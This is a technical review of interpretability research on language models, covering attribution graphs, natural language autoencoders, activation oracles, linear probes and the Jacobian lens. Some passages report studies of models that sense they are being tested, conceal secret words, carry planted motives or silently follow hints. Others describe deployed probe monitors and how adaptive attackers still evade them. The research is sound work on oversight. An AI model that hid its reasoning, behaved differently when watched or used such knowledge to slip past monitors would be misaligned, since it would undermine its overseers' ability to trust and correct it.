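In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" and "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". Direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

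The researchers checked the two-step route by intervening in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places other than US states also worked, although some required activating the new features more strongly.

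A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento", so this result is good evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on that step. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to set them to a negative multiple of their original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

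Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, which guarantees the predicted direct effects on features before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

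Another experiment gave less consistent results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have changed the answer to 92, but it changed to 91.

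The case closest to debugging involves made-up answers. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. The researchers found some evidence that Haiku wrongly credited a paper to a real author because the name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model hadn't learned which papers the author wrote.

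### How faithful the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Running the replacement model without corrections is a stricter test of how well it matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku. Barez and colleagues add that the test texts were short and resembled the transcoder's training data, and they advise checking the match again for each new model and task.

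Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they perturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over more layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

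The cross-layer design can remove steps from the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omitted how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in the per-layer graph.

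The sparsity penalty encourages such merging because it is smaller for one feature that writes at two layers than for two features that write at one layer each. It encourages absorption in sparse autoencoders in much the same way. Lange and others argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism altogether. When a user asked, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Jailbreaks often use odd text like this, so the graphs may fail on the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

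The graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. The researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", to find the suppressed "can't answer" features.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained this in small models, where one attention head marks each word with the word before it and a later "induction" head attends to the word marked "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph explained less than older methods had.

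A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between the current position and an earlier one is a product of their activations. If each activation is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \, \big(u_i^{\top} W u_j\big)$$

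Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature activations at the current and earlier positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ contains the head's weights. The remaining terms are for biases and reconstruction errors.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from the attention calculation in a small share of the heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead.

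The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded if the colour suited the object, and others if it clashed. Haiku did not clearly work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

One drawback of these additions is that edges passing through MLPs are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. The method also can't automatically identify why a head ignored other positions. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that Haiku attended to the option with "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how those features arose.

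*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model, by training GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model.

### Replications and cheaper graphs

Anthropic released open-source tools for drawing attribution graphs, initially for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Two of its research fellows wrote the software with guidance from researchers on the original work. EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own versions. In a joint overview on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several groups report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The mechanisms in these small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

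Cost is one reason for working with small models. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ dimensions, and $e$ times as many features as dimensions in each layer, Barez and colleagues count

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

weights in a cross-layer transcoder. Separate transcoders for each layer need $2 e L d^2$, so the cross-layer version is $(L+3)/4$ times as large, or 7 times for a model with 25 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics card.

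The extra size improves the graphs. A common measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes. On one example, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones with the same total number of features. The Neuronpedia overview also found per-layer transcoders worse, but by a smaller margin. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved the score by 0.04 over a per-layer design by letting the layers share a fixed total of active features.

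Arora and colleagues use the model's own neurons instead of transcoders, which removes the need for extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Earlier comparisons measured an MLP's output, where the contributions of its neurons are mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better gradient method, around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs.

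They also repeated the state-capital experiment on Llama. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This is probably the most valuable replication, because it used a different model and a different kind of node.

It is less clear whether neurons can replace learned features in general. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and scored better on the team's graph measures, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In its tests on 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, but another type of transcoder did not.

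Researchers have also extended attribution graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma 3 4B, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to models that generate images. For two of these image generators, the median rank correlations between the graph's estimates and the effects of ablation were 0.64 and 0.57. Building a graph took an average of 46 minutes for the first model and 23 minutes for the second.

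### From one prompt to a general account

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, by itself, how it adds any two numbers. The Neuronpedia overview also warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using a form of trigonometry, much like the waves in the small network that learned remainders. The graphs instead show many separate features that work like entries in an addition table. The table description may predict the same answers as the helix description, but it hides the general rule.

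Feature splitting makes it harder to compare prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model uses much the same mechanism.

Reading the graphs is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and writes a description of each group, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also aims to reduce the manual work.

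Anyone who labels features can easily get the labels wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had given after reading text examples. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

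## Explanations in words: natural language autoencoders

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs still have to put the results into words. Textual methods have a language model do this by writing a phrase or a few paragraphs about a unit or an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the best-known textual method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

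Anyone can read the text, but its accuracy is hard to judge because nobody has a correct translation of an activation to compare it with. Researchers can test whether a reader who has only the text can predict or reconstruct the activation's values. They can also compare the text with the input the model was processing. Finally, they can edit the text, convert the edit into a change in the activation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

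### From captions to questions

The first textual methods described units. MILAN, a 2022 system for image networks, collects the image regions $E$ that activate a unit most and looks for the caption $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises captions such as "an object", which would fit almost any unit.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description. It then guessed the activations on other text from the description alone, which is called simulation. Each description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 2, 10 and 0, the correlation is about 0.92. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000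 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers that a description can score well by capturing something merely correlated with what the neuron responds to. Such a description may fail on different text.

These descriptions are global, whereas Patchscopes (2024) is used to describe a single activation. Researchers copy the activation into another run of the model, in place of the "?" in a prompt such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?", and the model continues the text. This needs no extra training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that models trained for the task do substantially better.

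LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. Training requires questions with known answers, so researchers put the answer in an earlier instruction. For example, a user tells the assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers take activations from the conversation and train the model to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

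Activation oracles extend this training to yes-or-no questions and to predicting the words around an activation. As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes, the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder. If $r$ is the oracle's own activation at that position and $h$ is the one to be explained, the oracle continues from

$$r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

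However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the tokens just before a model answered "A" or "B" scored 0.55 at predicting the answer, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

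### A round trip through English

An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor $R$, which has only the layers up to the one where the activation came from, reads the passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

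$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the text that $V$ wrote about it.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the NLA}}{\text{average error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

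Training from scratch didn't work well. The verbaliser had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

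The two parts then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is separate words and gradients can't pass back through them. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it was after the warm start.

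The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* later tested Anthropic's public NLAs on fresh data and found an FVE of 0.712. The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the FVE rose while the text became garbled.

### Changing a rhyme

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme. Earlier work with attribution graphs found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

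To test this, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

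The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

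Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering may instead have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but it doesn't show that the activation contains a belief.

A real debugging case is more persuasive. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, Russian kept coming up in the NLA's explanations, even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not. They later found such examples in the data, which supported the idea independently of the NLA.

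### Unspoken suspicions

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the text indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real claude.ai conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned a test.

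For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model grade the NLA's text for each. One positive grade was enough to flag the whole transcript. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of a positive grade, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 26\%$$

Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a figure of 26% can occur even when very few readings are positive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the figures are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

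Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked the NLA's figures by trying to change that suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the figures in the expected direction. Making the prompts of 11 tests more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

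Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. This matters for SWE-bench, where the benchmark's name sometimes appeared in the text, because a model can recognise the format of a well-known set of problems without concluding that someone is testing it.

### Invented details

Many of an NLA's statements about the input are false. For example, given a passage on the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% about details.

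Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell which claims to trust. Deleting a true claim from the text usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the text for neighbouring tokens. The researchers recommend reading for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

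In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model read only the NLA's text and answered questions about the original passage, such as its topic or tense. It also had to pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates. A judge with access to the passage checked the NLA's claims.

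| Model the NLA reads | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A text can therefore be useful as a whole even when most of its claims fail the check. For one passage about a singer's real name, the NLA's text correctly indicated that a real name was coming but gave several made-up names.

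The last column probably makes the NLAs look somewhat worse than they are, because the judge compared each claim with the passage rather than with the model's computation. For example, the word "rabbit" had not yet appeared at the line break in the couplet, so a claim that the poem was about a rabbit would have counted as unsupported even though it revealed the model's plan.

Further training may not make the explanations more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

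### High scores for false text

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose a verbaliser writes "cat" whenever it should write "dog" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back. If $\sigma$ stands for the swap, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a human reader would be wrong about every cat and dog.

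Zhang and Turner showed that something similar can happen in training. They told Claude to write false summaries for the warm start and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B on them. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Both NLAs were usually right about the last word of the passage, which seems to account for much of the score. An NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the passage still reached 0.67.

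The warm start only partly determines what the verbaliser writes. When Zhang and Turner added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed specific claims in the text one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In small synthetic experiments, all five standard runs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on.

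Anthropic's NLAs showed little sign of such codes, because paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found evidence of a private convention in Gemma's NLA but not in Qwen's.

Even without a code, the text may be too imprecise for a reader who needs exact facts. Denamganaï gave a language model the NLA's text about a conversation and asked it to pick the true description of that conversation from a set in which the others had one or two claims altered. A score of 0% meant the text helped no more than text about a different conversation, and 100% meant the model always chose correctly. The model scored 12% with text from the NLA for Qwen and about 25% with text from the one for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, the same model scored 92% to 100%.

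Šekrst and Geld also distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it. Suppose the text says that an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is trying to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, so the second, which is the one an investigator cares about, could be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of deleting claims about the input but not claims about the model's reasoning, so their results don't address this objection.

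Changing the training objective helps to some extent. Lek and colleagues noticed that the usual objective can fail to reward correct partial information. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. Their variant, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and "horizontal" then helps it remove the noise. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

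In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague. Doing it only for 50 extra steps at the end made the claims substantially more accurate, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they had added to the activations.

### Knowledge from the verbaliser

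The verbaliser is a complete language model and may add its own knowledge. A verbaliser that detects a carrot and a rhyme could guess "rabbit" even if the original model had not planned that word. The steering experiment makes this unlikely for the couplet, but most readings have not been tested this way. Activation oracles have the same problem. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive subjects. The oracle was built from one of these models, so it already contained the censored facts and could have answered without reading them from the activation.

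One control is to keep the input the same and change only the activation. In *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J-space*, an NLA read activations from neutral text with and without an added concept. It named the concept 46% of the time when the concept had been added and never otherwise. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

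Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's text could reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read the NLA's text than when it read the document. This is good evidence that the text can reveal such information. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so for these questions a developer could ask a stronger model instead.

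### The model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is easy to confuse with an NLA's output because both are English text about what a model is doing. The model generates the chain of thought itself and uses it as input while producing the answer, so it can affect the result. An NLA's text is generated afterwards by a separate model from a single activation, and it has no effect on the answer unless researchers use it for steering.

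A chain of thought and an NLA's explanation can both be inaccurate, because training usually rewards the chain of thought for leading to a good answer and the explanation for leading to a good reconstruction. Models sometimes follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and an NLA would be especially valuable if it exposed such omissions.

The results so far are discouraging. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints, had them answer without written reasoning, and reran the questions without the hints to see which answers had depended on the hints. A linear probe could detect this dependence in the activations, but the NLAs' text never mentioned the hint.

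Bazzani and Mossing gave a model 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by a question with a wrong answer marked. They tried to tell from the NLA's text whether the square had caused a mistake. Performance stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe shows that at least some activations do contain this information, so the verbaliser may be leaving it out.

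### Layers and cost

An NLA normally reads one layer, and what it finds can depend on which layer it reads. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed six of the secret words more reliably when it read an earlier layer. In Anthropic's test on a model with a planted motive, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Giving the verbaliser 28 layers at once made it better at detecting the secret words and concepts added at an early layer.

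NLAs also require a lot of compute, which limits how much a developer can read. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics cards. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made secret words harder to find, because the signal was strongest at the start of the model's reply and the average diluted it. Averaging worked better for passages where the model had made up a fact, since every token in the passage carried some sign of this. Detection improved with longer stretches, until the stretch extended beyond the made-up passage.

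## Reading a model while it generates text: probes and the Jacobian lens

Natural language autoencoders are far too slow to check an answer while the model is still generating it. A live monitor needs a measurement that takes little enough compute to repeat at every token. It also needs a threshold above which the software stops the answer or sends it for a closer check.

The usual choice is a linear probe. For token $i$, it computes

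$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at one layer, and training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The model computes $h_i$ anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication per dimension. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means 8,192 multiplications on top of roughly 70 billion for the token itself.

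### Rare events and false alarms

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the time if the event is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt to write malware, and that a detector catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. A million conversations include 100 attempts, of which it catches 90. It also flags 9,999 harmless conversations. The share of alarms that are real is

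$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Catching all 100 attempts would raise the share of alarms that are real attempts to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, but that requires a higher threshold, which usually means missing more attempts.

Checking every token makes the false-alarm problem worse. If errors were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for a 500-token answer would require a rate of about 0.002% per token.

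### Invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. They chose these entities because each occupies a definite stretch of tokens, whereas checking a whole claim usually means waiting for the end of the sentence.

Five open models with 7 to 70 billion weights wrote long factual answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each entity in them after searching the web for evidence. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the same procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

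The table gives the chance that a wrong item scores higher than a correct one, for Llama 3.3 70B. The items are entities in the first three rows and whole answers in the last row. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The last column adds LoRA, which also trains small changes to the layers before the probe.

| Text | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
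|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result for mathematics is surprising because the training labels covered only entities. LoRA has the drawback of altering the model it monitors. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, however, adding a penalty for changing the output preserved nearly all of the gain. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further improvements from nonlinear probes.

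These scores are still low for an alarm that detects invented entities. At a threshold where the LoRA probe wrongly flags 10% of real entities in long answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 45 real names and 5 invented ones, it would typically catch three or four of the invented names and wrongly flag four or five of the real ones.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model at the first token with a probe score above a threshold and having it output "I don't know". The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for production. The probes may also miss false statements about real entities, such as a claim that places a real person in the wrong city.

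A probe trained on one model also worked on text from the others, with scores typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on its own model's text. In this setup, the probe's model processes the finished text, so the probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote it. Its success therefore isn't good evidence that the writing model's activations encoded that a claim was invented. The probe may be detecting claims that any broadly trained model would represent as doubtful, which would also help explain why larger models made better detectors.

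### Probes in production

Companies began to report using probes on real traffic in 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to identify because legitimate security work involves very similar ones.

Long prompts caused trouble for the simplest probes, which average their scores over all tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the harmful passage disappears in the harmless text. One of the new designs takes the highest score instead:

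$$\sum_k \max_j \,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after some processing, and each $v_k$ is a learned direction.

The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked better still, although the error bars were wide. The combined system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the remaining 8% of cases to Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. However, the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

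*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Anthropic tested. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that checked every exchange.

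A low flag rate doesn't show how many flags are correct. If one in every 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system flagged five, including the harmful one, four of the five flags would be false alarms.

### Following a trait

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, track broader traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then subtract the average activations:

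$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The projection $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends in the trait's direction $v$. Its value just before an answer begins helps predict how strongly the answer will show the trait.

The same calculation works during training. A developer can run a fixed set of prompts through each checkpoint and plot the average reading next to the loss. In the original experiments, shifts along these vectors during extra training correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. The vectors also helped identify, before training, which data would cause unwanted changes.

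Persona vectors and probes require someone to choose a property in advance, whereas a lens gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies that step to an earlier layer:

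$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. This needs no training, but it assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. Readings from early layers are often unintelligible, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM.

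Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference between layers. They measure how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. The result is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, which they average over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

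The average also covers every position $t$ and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so the lens can detect words the model may generate later. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "spider" as $(1, 0)$, but the unembedding vector for "spider" is $(0, 1)$. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 before rescaling. If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, $J_\ell$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, and the score becomes 1.

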